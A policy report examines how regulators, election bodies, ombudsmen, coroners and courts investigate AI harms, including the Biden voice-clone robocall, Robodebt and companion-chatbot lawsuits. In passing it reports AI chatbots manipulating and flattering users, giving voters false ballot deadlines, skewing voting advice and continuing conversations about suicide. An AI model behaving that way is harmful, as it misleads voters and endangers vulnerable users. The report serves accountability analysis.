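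Officials who obtain information under the Digital Services Act (DSA) can use it to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and vice versa. This could slow down a case about a chatbot on a large platform. If the Commission learned from its DSA file on X that Grok manipulated users, it might have to request the same evidence again unless X agreed to its reuse.

Since December 2, 2026, the amendments have also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applies even if nobody shares the images, so it covers the private use of Grok that Ofcom could not investigate.

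Banning nudification tools doesn't by itself take them offline. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on December 3 that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. These tools also cause civic harm, since they may discourage women from public life. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, but found live manipulated images of only eight. Most of the others appeared in search records or on pages advertising the tools. They argue that the EU's rules mostly work after the damage and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while much of the harm comes from small offshore sites.

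### The separate powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce rules for general-purpose AI models, the underlying systems that companies adapt for many products. The rules require every developer of these models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, which the Commission says include "harmful manipulation" and threats to fundamental rights.

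The AI Office could help with a problem that begins in the model, such as a tendency to flatter users that appears in hundreds of apps. It could ask the model's developer how it tested for that tendency and what it did about the results. Unlike in a case under Article 5, the Office would not need to show that one person suffered significant harm. But a companion app's maker may have written the character's instructions and decided how it says goodbye, and the model's developer may know nothing about either. A regulator would still need Article 5 and the app maker's records to investigate those choices.

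## Election and broadcasting regulators

A false message about voting does most of its damage before the polls close, and election regulators are used to working against a deadline. They also know the rules that such a message is likely to misstate. Voters and journalists already treat them as the authority on where, when and how to vote, so they may trust a correction from an election regulator more than one from a consumer or privacy agency.

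Election regulators mostly have power over candidates, parties and campaign money, and broadcasting regulators over stations and phone companies. Few of them have authority over companies that build chatbots or voice-cloning tools. Several regulators may therefore be able to act against a person who uses AI to deceive voters even when none can act against the company that made the tool.

### The New Hampshire robocall

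Calls that imitated President Biden reached thousands of New Hampshire voters on January 21, 2024, two days before the primary. The message told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television services, reconstructed the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). According to the order, a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and emailed it on Saturday morning to a street magician he knew who could use AI tools. The magician made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions just over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

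Kramer then looked through campaign finance records for a phone number to display on voters' caller ID. He chose the number of a prominent New Hampshire Democrat who was running a write-in campaign for Biden, because he thought people would be more likely to answer a local number. A company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls for him on Sunday evening.

Confused voters began phoning the Democrat back minutes after the calls started. On Monday morning the Democrat reported the calls to New Hampshire's attorney general. The FCC investigated with the attorney general's office, a task force of state attorneys general, the US Justice Department and the phone industry's group for tracing illegal calls.

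Investigators found Kramer by tracing the calls rather than the voice. The industry group identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company to carry some of them. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company that had the same owners and used Life's equipment. Life also identified Kramer as the client. The FCC obtained much of this information through subpoenas.

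Pindrop, a company that analyzes audio for signs of fraud, provided a second line of evidence when it concluded that ElevenLabs' software had generated the voice. The magician went public on February 23 and said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Three days later Kramer admitted responsibility.

By February 6, investigators had traced the calls far enough for the FCC to order Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and for New Hampshire to send Life a similar order. This took about two weeks, much faster than most investigations of chatbots so far, but the orders still came two weeks after the primary.

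### The FCC's legal theory

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act for the false phone number, not for imitating the president. The act forbids knowingly sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

The FCC had to show three things:

1. Kramer acted knowingly. He had chosen the number himself and told Voice Broadcasting to use it.
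2. The caller ID was misleading or inaccurate. It belonged to someone who had nothing to do with the calls.
3. He intended to defraud or cause harm. The FCC found both. It pointed to the false claim about saving a vote, the fake voice and the borrowed number, which it said were meant to deprive people of their vote.

Ordinary fraud also requires that somebody relied on the falsehood, but the Act doesn't, because it punishes the intent. The FCC therefore didn't have to prove that any voter stayed home because of the call.

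This theory is weak because it depends on which number Kramer displayed. The Act does not prohibit any particular message, and the fake voice mattered only as further evidence of his intent. If he had displayed his own number, the FCC would have needed a different law, such as the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On February 8, 2024, the FCC confirmed that this phrase covers AI-generated voices.

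The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was so serious.

### Who paid

Lingo settled for $1 million, down from the $2 million the FCC had initially sought, according to WBUR (2024). It also agreed to check more carefully who its customers are and to follow strict rules for verifying caller ID. These changes may protect future elections more than the payment does, since they apply to every customer that wants to send out thousands of calls.

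Kramer never responded to the substance of the FCC's charges and has refused to pay. The FCC can't take the money itself, so the Justice Department has to sue for it, as it did in an earlier case to recover $9.9 million from a Montana man over nearly 5,000 robocalls with false caller ID.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer admitted arranging the calls but said he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not approved its date, and that the voter suppression law therefore did not apply. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, since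 the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot.

Jurors apparently accepted at least part of one of these arguments, though the verdict doesn't show which. Both arguments depended on definitions in election law. The FCC avoided those definitions because a false caller ID is illegal whether or not the election counts.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters brought the last case, a federal lawsuit based on the Voting Rights Act, the phone law and New Hampshire's election laws. In a 2025 settlement (League of Women Voters, 2025), Life and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters". Kramer did not appear in court, and on November 21, 2025, the judge ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant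 Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that he said he would not pay that either.

Nearly two years after the calls, only a phone company had agreed to pay a large sum. None of these cases targeted ElevenLabs. That may be fair, because Kramer said that even the magician did not know how he would use the recording. But phone law would have given a regulator no obvious power to ask ElevenLabs why its software would clone a president's voice two days before an election.

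### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance law. In July 2023, ahead of the 2024 election, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to write a rule confirming that the law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The request received more than 2,000 public comments.

In September 2024 the FEC's commissioners declined to make new rules on AI and instead adopted an interpretive rule, which explains how the FEC reads existing law. The vote was 5 to 1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024) by the AAPC, the political consultants' association. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the law is "technology neutral", so it applies to fraud by AI just as it does to fraud by forged signature.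 The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) points out that such a rule is guidance and does not bind campaigns.

The commissioners who supported the decision had different reasons. Sean Cooksey, then the chairman, thought new regulation would be harmful, and his statement warned that "clumsy" rules would hold back AI's potential to bring more people into politics and could intrude on political speech. *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* presented the same decision as an important bipartisan step that made clear AI fraud was already illegal.

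The technology-neutral reading is sensible as far as it goes. The trouble is that the law itself is narrow. It forbids two things:

- a candidate, or a candidate's agent, may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them
- nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money

Kramer's robocall would probably have fallen outside both. He asked nobody for money, and he told reporters that he had acted alone (Fortune (2024)). Public Citizen's proposal also concerned candidates and their agents, so the FEC would have had trouble applying it to him even if it had granted the request in full. The U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House in July, would explicitly include AI-generated content in the same ban. Its stated purpose is to clarify the ban, which may not be enough if the ban doesn't cover people like Kramer.

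The FEC currently cannot enforce even the narrow law. It needs four commissioners to make decisions, and only two of its six seats are filled. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026) reported in October that it could not open investigations, issue fines, write rules or give candidates formal legal guidance. By December it had gone 19 months without a quorum, its longest such period in half a century, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The same report said dozens of complaints were likely to be dismissed. The law remains in force, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, as Garrett (2025) explains for the Congressional Research Service. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026) urged the Senate in April to act on two nominees, who would be just enough to restore a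 quorum.

Members of Congress have tried to fill the gap with letters. In May 2026 Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked the heads of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, how their chatbots would handle political bias, misinformation and unreliable sources (Rep. Mike Lawler's office, *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections*, 2026). These are the right questions, but two congressmen cannot compel a company to answer them. In July they wrote to the Justice Department, two security agencies and the FEC, which could not legally hold a vote at the time, asking them to work together to protect the midterms from AI risks.

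The FCC has a quorum, but it has moved toward loosening regulation since Donald Trump won the presidency. In May 2024 it proposed requiring political ads on television and radio to disclose their use of AI. The proposal would not have covered online-only ads, and the agency was still working on AI rules when Trump won. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on cellphones without the recipient's consent. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), so the restriction stayed in place through the midterms.

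### Complaints from the 2026 midterms

Federal agencies have largely stayed out of regulating AI in political ads, so states have taken on the work. By June 2026, more than 30 states had some type of law on such ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Many of these laws require a label, and judges have blocked some of the stricter ones for limiting free speech.

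The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material during the election cycle, and most did not disclose it to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Goldin (2026) also reported for the Associated Press, in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, that state laws had not stopped campaigns from leaving out that disclosure.

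Oregon's secretary of state, who runs the state's elections, has looked into at least two cases. One concerns Jonathan Lockwood, a former congressional candidate who depicted his political rivals in a series of outlandish AI videos (VanderHart, 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*). Few viewers would have mistaken the videos for real footage.

The second case is subtler and probably more misleading. A group opposing Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for chair of Multnomah County, posted a picture of her that seemed to come from a 2023 television interview. In the altered version, her skin was grayer, her expression was joyless, and the leaves behind her had turned brown. A supporter complained to the state on October 19, two weeks before the election, that the picture made Brim-Edwards look 15 to 20 years older.

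Evidence of AI use was easy to find. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) reports that the picture's file data included the words "made with Google AI". A top donor said that the volunteer who designed the website had used Photoshop, not AI. The group took the picture off its website after a reporter called about the complaint, before the state's investigation had any effect, but the picture was still on Instagram the next day.

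Similar disputes arose elsewhere. New York's Democratic chair complained that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, had broken the state's disclosure law with AI-generated ads (Hughes, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*, 2026). In Wisconsin, a resident complained to the state ethics commission about an ad in which Representative Derrick Van Orden used an AI image of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, whose campaign had already sent him a cease-and-desist letter (Focal News, *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image*, 2026). A deepfake of a Colorado state senator led to a court case that CBS News called precedent-setting (*Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case*, 2026).

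All of these cases concern the people who published an ad. Even in Oregon, where the file named Google's AI, the state had to decide whether the group should have added a label. Focusing on the publisher is reasonable for an attack ad, since the person who ordered it decided to deceive, but it doesn't help when a chatbot misleads voters and no campaign is involved. New York's attorney general warned in October that chatbots can give wrong polling places, deadlines and voting requirements, and advised voters not to rely on them (*New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026)).

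### Chatbots that misinform voters

Election officials had faced this problem in 2024. After President Biden left the race on July 21, Grok told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had already passed in nine states, when it had not passed in any of them. The false answer implied that Kamala Harris could not replace Biden on the ballot there.

On August 5 the secretaries of state of Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Washington, Michigan and New Mexico wrote to Elon Musk, X's owner. They said the false answer had spread to millions of people through posts on X and that the company had taken until July 31 to correct it. They asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, as OpenAI already did. Later that month X began directing such users to Vote.gov, a federal government site.

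The episode shows what election officials do well. They recognized the error because they set or administer the deadlines themselves, and they proposed a simple remedy that did not require retraining a model. But they could only request the correction, and they did not demand Grok's records, so the public never learned how many people got the wrong answer or why the correction took ten days.

A chatbot can also mislead voters without getting any checkable fact wrong. In October 2025, about a week before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of chatbots as voting advisers. It compared four well-known chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch websites that match people with parties based on their views on a list of issues. The testers gave the chatbots the views of invented voters and recorded which party each one recommended.

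The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56 percent of cases, and for one chatbot the share was over 80 percent. Some other parties, including the centrist Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the invented voter's views matched their program exactly.

The comparison is useful because it has something close to a right answer. Officials only have to check whether a chatbot points voters to the party whose positions they hold, without judging which party deserves support. The test does not establish that the chatbots' makers intended any bias. It also can't measure how many real voters followed such advice, which would require experiments on persuasion. Using only public access to the products, the authority found a civic harm that no election regulator was looking for. It warned people not to use chatbots for voting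 advice and called on the companies to prevent such use.

### Britain, South Korea and Brazil

Like the FEC, Britain's Electoral Commission regulates donations and campaign spending. It can demand documents and interview people. Since 2023, online campaign material has had to carry an "imprint" that names whoever is responsible for it. Voters could learn from an imprint who published a deepfake, but not that it is fake, and the Commission does not regulate the truth of campaign claims. Its maximum fine is £20,000 for each offense, which a well-funded campaign could treat as an ordinary expense. In 2025 the government proposed raising it to £500,000.

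South Korea's rule is much stricter. Since January 2024 its election law has banned campaign deepfakes that are hard to tell from reality during the 90 days before a vote. The ban covers even labeled deepfakes, which are allowed earlier in the campaign. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. The National Election Commission, which runs the country's elections, reported 129 violations in the first three weeks.

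A ban for a fixed period is quicker to enforce because officials don't have to show that a video misled anyone or that its maker meant it to. But the ban can also cover harmless videos, such as a candidate's own AI-generated greeting. It applies only to campaigning, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has the broadest powers of the three. It organizes elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges the disputes that follow. Under the rules it adopted in February 2024, campaigns must label AI-generated material and may not use deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, even with the consent of the person shown. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their candidacy or, if elected, their office.

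In October 2022, between the two rounds of the presidential election, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court gave itself authority to order platforms to remove false claims about the voting process within two hours, or one hour close to election day. Platforms that failed to comply faced fines of at least 100,000 reais per hour of delay. Under the court's 2024 rules, platforms can also be liable if they do not immediately remove certain kinds of content, including deepfakes, during the campaign.

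No US body could have acted that quickly on the New Hampshire robocall or Grok's false deadlines. But the same judges write the rule, decide whether someone has broken it and order the removal, and a platform with an hour to respond will usually delete the content before appealing. If the court wrongly orders the removal of a true statement two days before a vote, the correction will probably come too late.

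## Ombudsmen, coroners and proposals for a new investigating body

Ombudsmen, coroners and accident investigators have far less power than Brazil's electoral court. They find out what happened and usually publish an account and suggest changes, but they leave courts and regulators to decide who is liable.

Supporters of a fact-finding body argue that people talk more openly to investigators who can't fine them. A fact-finder also doesn't need to suspect that anyone broke the law before it investigates. If a companion chatbot complied with every rule and a user's mental health still deteriorated over six months, a regulator might have to close the case, but a fact-finder could keep investigating the cause.

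### What an ombudsman can do

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints, usually about public bodies. Complaining is normally free and doesn't require a lawyer. Most ombudsmen can ask for an agency's files, question its staff and start an investigation without a complaint. They can recommend an apology, a new decision or a better process, but the agency can usually refuse to follow their recommendations.

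These powers suit harms that a government causes with its own software, such as wrong advice from a benefits chatbot. The maker of a private companion app is normally outside an ombudsman's remit. (The privacy ombudsman in the Character.AI bankruptcy has a different role, advising the court on the sale.) But legislators can extend the remit to private companies. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, for example, is also the country's private health insurance ombudsman.

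### How Robodebt worked

The fullest test of an ombudsman's ability to investigate a harmful automated system comes from Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt calculated welfare debts using fixed rules written by people and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. Two investigators with very different powers examined it several years apart.

The Department of Human Services launched the online system in July 2016. The software compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with the figures employers had given the tax office. If the two differed, the department asked the recipient to confirm or correct the figures. If the recipient didn't respond or gave incomplete information, the software filled the gaps by spreading the tax office's total evenly over the period of employment.

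Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so this averaging could create a false debt. Suppose a student is employed by a café for a year, earns A$13,000 in the first six months, then gets no shifts and claims benefits. Averaging gives A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The student now appears to have hidden income in fortnights when they correctly reported earning nothing.

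Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies a year. With the new system, the department expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. The department saved work partly by no longer using its legal power to get pay records from employers. Recipients had to find those records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

### What the Ombudsman found and missed

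The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office received 1,563 approaches about the welfare service in January 2017, up from 835 the previous July. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, investigated and published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that April (Glenn, 2017). The report found that the first letters were unclear and left out the phone number of the team that could help. Many people had not realized that the software would average their income. The system had also automatically added a 10 percent recovery fee when people did not reply, even though some had never received the letter.

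Glenn made eight recommendations, and the department accepted all of them. Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying them out.

Those recommendations made an unlawful scheme easier to use. Glenn wrote that he was satisfied the debts were accurate, given the information the department had at the time. This was right in a narrow sense, because the software applied its rules correctly. But he did not say whether the law allowed the department to base a debt on averaged income, and he left out a passage on legality that his office had drafted. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes a royal commission's later verdict that the investigation "did more harm than good". Supporters of the scheme had used the investigation to defend it against critics.

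The departments involved were also dishonest with the Ombudsman. They gave incomplete answers and withheld key documents, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*. Glenn, who evidently didn't know this, thanked the Department of Human Services in his report for its cooperation. He could have issued formal notices, which carry penalties for refusal, but his office made only requests, apparently because it assumed public servants would answer in good faith.

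There was plenty of evidence for an investigator to find. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis, done two years before Robodebt launched, in which the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. The two amounts differed in just over 95 percent of cases. Also in 2014, a government lawyer advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law.

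### What the Royal Commission established

In a court case in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, an admission the Ombudsman had not obtained. It took a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, to explain how the scheme had survived for so long.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 200 notices demanding information and 180 demanding documents. The government produced more than 958,000 documents in response, and 115 witnesses gave evidence. In July 2023 the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported that officials had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead the Cabinet.

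Holmes treated the psychological harm as a central finding, writing that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". According to the BBC's *Robodebt*, the inquiry found at least three known suicides as a result of the scheme and was confident that there had been other such tragedies. The mothers of two young men who died gave evidence. AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that by July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, but did not order a comprehensive review.

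A royal commission does not award damages, so Holmes could make these findings without any family first winning a lawsuit. But she made them seven years after the launch, too late to protect anyone from the harm.

Compelled testimony can also make punishment harder. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a former senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, but it did not refer her to prosecutors. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions made during the investigation were not admissible in a criminal trial and that the remaining evidence was too weak.

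### Stronger powers for fact-finders

In response to the Royal Commission, the Australian government introduced a bill in 2024 that would require officials to help the Ombudsman and let the Ombudsman's staff search an agency's electronic records themselves. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman have since taken effect. Direct access would be just as useful for investigating an AI company, because investigators without it can request a document only if they know or guess that it exists. The Ombudsman told the Senate committee that his office, not the agency under investigation, must decide what is relevant.

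The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that the government consider creating or expanding a body to audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts. Such scrutiny would probably have exposed Robodebt, since anyone who understood the benefit rules could have seen what was wrong with averaging income. A language model has no equivalent rule to read, so auditors would have to test how it behaves, which takes more skill and gives less certain answers.

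### Article 77 of the AI Act

Article 77 of the EU's AI Act gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and some human rights institutions, access to companies' documents. Under the version adopted in 2024, these bodies can demand the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems if they need it for their work. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system violated someone's rights, the bodies can ask the national market regulator to organize a technical test.

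An equality body that suspects discrimination could learn a lot this way. The power is much less useful for the harms in companion chatbot cases, because the high-risk list mostly covers uses such as hiring, education, public benefits and policing. The list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general assistant that gives a voter the wrong deadline probably doesn't qualify, because its maker doesn't intend it to influence votes. The Act might not have covered Robodebt, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

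It is unclear whether any body has used Article 77, and a request need not become public. There may also be few documents to request yet, because companies don't have to write them until the main duties for these high-risk uses apply. When the European Commission proposed the changes that became the 2026 amendments, it wanted to postpone those duties to as late as December 2027.

### How a coroner can reach a private product

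Coroners' authority is not limited to particular industries, so they can examine any product that may have contributed to a death. In England and Wales, they investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. They establish who died, and when, where and how, but the law forbids them to find anyone criminally or civilly liable. They can require people to give evidence and produce documents, although this is hard to enforce against a company abroad.

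Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, executives from Pinterest and Instagram's owner, Meta, gave evidence in person. The court heard that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

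This was an official finding that psychological harm from commercial products had contributed to a child's death, and her family did not have to sue anyone to get it. But the inquest took place almost five years after she died, partly because getting data from the companies was so difficult.

When an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths, the coroner must also send a report to whoever may be able to reduce that risk. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* says that recipients have 56 days to reply in writing and that most reports and replies become public. The risk need not have caused the death under investigation, according to its *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022). A coroner who noticed dangerous replies in a chat log could therefore warn the company even if those replies had not affected the person who died. However,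 the coroner cannot tell the company what to change, and the company can reply that it will change nothing.

Access to the evidence may depend on luck, because many parents would not know their child's login details. The coroner in Leo Barber's case found that a website had probably reinforced his decision to end his life and so contributed to his death. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Leo Barber Prevention of future deaths report* (2025) records that police could examine his online activity only because his parents knew the usernames and passwords he was likely to have used.

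At least one inquest has examined a chatbot. In March 2026, coroner Christopher Wilkinson heard that a teenager had asked ChatGPT about suicide before his death. Bridgehead's *Vital Signs*, which collects quotations from news reports, quotes Wilkinson as saying that ChatGPT seemed to show some worry about why the boy was asking, but that "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He was commenting on what he had read, so he evidently had some record of the exchange. Such a record lets a coroner judge how a chatbot answered one person, but finding out how often it answers other people the same way requires a wider investigation.

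The Online Safety Act now lets Ofcom obtain information about a dead child's online activity for a coroner, which should help in cases like Molly Russell's. This power may not help with purely private chatbots, because the Act doesn't cover some of them. Coroners also don't hold inquests for people who survive, or for voters whom a chatbot has misled.

### The case for an AI accident investigator

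Researchers at CSET want a permanent body that would not have to wait for a death. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend an independent agency modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US plane crashes and other transport accidents. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Anyone else, including users and journalists, could report voluntarily.
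2. An independent board would choose the significant incidents and look for their root causes.
3. The board would publish safety recommendations based on what it found.
4. Companies and regulators would decide whether to adopt them.

The combination of compulsory and voluntary reports is meant to fix a problem that Dixon and Frase found in US healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed many incidents and states recorded them in ways that were hard to compare. They would also require companies to design AI systems that investigators can examine. One option is a version of a plane's flight recorder that could save a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident. For a companion chatbot, a useful snapshot would probably include the model version, the character's hidden instructions, anything the system had stored about the user and any safety warnings it had triggered.

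The NTSB has no regulatory power, and Wei and Heim think this is partly why it works. They compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few systems work well for both learning from accidents and punishing those responsible. People are less willing to report a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. The Federal Aviation Administration dealt with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its confidential reporting system. Regulators may also prefer not to collect reports that could embarrass them.

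Companies have a reason to cooperate with the NTSB, because taking part in an investigation gives them access to information about the accident. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use many of the underlying facts. If that rule applied to chatbots, injured families might reasonably object that a jury could not hear a public body's conclusions about why a chatbot encouraged their child's despair.

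An AI board would also need a steady supply of cases. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. California's law focuses on catastrophic risks, so a user's slow decline would probably not trigger a report. Wei and Heim also describe AI incident investigation as immature, so a new board would have to develop many of its own methods.

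### What companies and authorities do after a reported harm

Public records suggest that harms often lead to a statement and not much more. For Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, the starting point was 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies. They used a language model to identify what companies, governments and others did after each one. Their four categories can overlap:

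| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging the harm | 54% |
| Attributing responsibility | 47% |
| Changing products, policies or laws | 28% |
| Providing a remedy to those affected | 15% |

The most common response, in 51 percent of cases, was a communication from the organization responsible. Compensation was mentioned in only 6 percent of cases, and a product or feature was withdrawn in 4 percent.

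These figures are approximate. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the language model had identified actions correctly 87 percent of the time and the people or organizations behind them 79 percent. The database relies mostly on news reports, so it would miss a private settlement or an unannounced change to a model. It also covers every kind of AI harm, so the numbers may be different for psychological and civic harms.

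Supporters of a new board can point to how rarely anything changes. An investigation that identified a cause would give companies something specific to fix and make a vague apology look inadequate. But the figures offer less support for the board as a way to get victims compensated. A board that can only make recommendations would not compensate them, and if most go without compensation because no one orders it, they need a court or a stronger regulator more than another report.

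### Cost and overlap

Serious investigations are expensive. The NTSB costs about $140 million a year. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that two other royal commissions cost about A$70 million (banking) and A$340 million (child abuse). An AI board could be much smaller if it chose only a few cases each year, but it would still have to compete with AI companies for engineers.

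A new board would also be one of several parties seeking evidence. After a death linked to a chatbot in the United States, the company may already face requests for similar records from the FTC, several attorneys general and the family's lawyers. While a lawsuit was pending, its employees might say little even to a friendly investigator, whatever legal protection applied to the board's conclusions.

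Existing investigations and lawsuits rarely produce a full public explanation, which weakens the objection that a new board would overlap with them. The board could reduce duplication by sharing technical evidence with regulators, but companies would then have less reason to trust it. Wei and Heim propose running separate systems for learning and for accountability, which means accepting some duplication.

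### Reconstructing a conversation

The comparison with transport is limited because harm from a companion chatbot often doesn't happen at a single moment, whereas a plane crashes at one place and time and leaves wreckage that investigators can examine.

A chatbot is in some respects easier to investigate than a crash. If the company has kept the chat log, it contains the whole conversation. Investigators could also rerun the conversation, which they can't do with a crash. A model's replies vary by chance, so one rerun would show little, but they could send the same message to a preserved copy of the model a thousand times and count the dangerous replies. They could then remove the character's instructions, or the stored information about the user, and count again. A large drop would be good evidence that the part they removed was responsible.

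This works only if the company has kept the right version of the model and everything that shaped its answers. It also explains only the chatbot's half of the conversation. To understand how the replies affected the user, investigators would have to talk to the user, if they survived, and to family, friends and doctors. Investigators might still disagree about whether the chatbot made things worse.

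Dixon and Frase warn that collecting data automatically with a recorder would raise concerns about security and companies' proprietary data. With companion chatbots, users' privacy is at least as serious a concern. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound, which is often enough to investigate a crash. An investigator of emotional dependence might need a year of someone's most private conversations, and the company would have to store such conversations for millions of people who never come to harm. Letting users or their families choose to release a log would protect privacy better, but the board would then see only the cases people brought to it.

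Investigators may be able to examine civic harms without anyone's private chat logs. They could ask a chatbot thousands of questions about voting and check the answers against the official rules, much as the Dutch data protection authority tested voting advice. They could do this before an election, while there is still time to correct the answers.

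## Injury lawsuits over companion chatbots

A court, unlike a fact-finding board, can order a chatbot company to pay a family. The injured person or their family can also start the case themselves, without first persuading a regulator to take it up.

Families' lawyers also value lawsuits because discovery lets them read the company's internal messages and question its staff under oath. If a jury awards damages, the company has a financial reason to redesign the chatbot. Legal scholars have long made similar arguments about other products. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With a chatbot, that is often the developer, who can change its replies for every user at once. Wendy Wagner argued in 2007 that injury lawsuits can uncover information about dangerous products that regulators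 fail to get.

Lawyers expected discovery in eight suits against OpenAI to require sworn testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, along with terabytes of records, according to a filing in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of these suits combine negligence and strict product liability claims. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused an injury. For strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show only that a defect in the product caused the injury, not that the company was careless.

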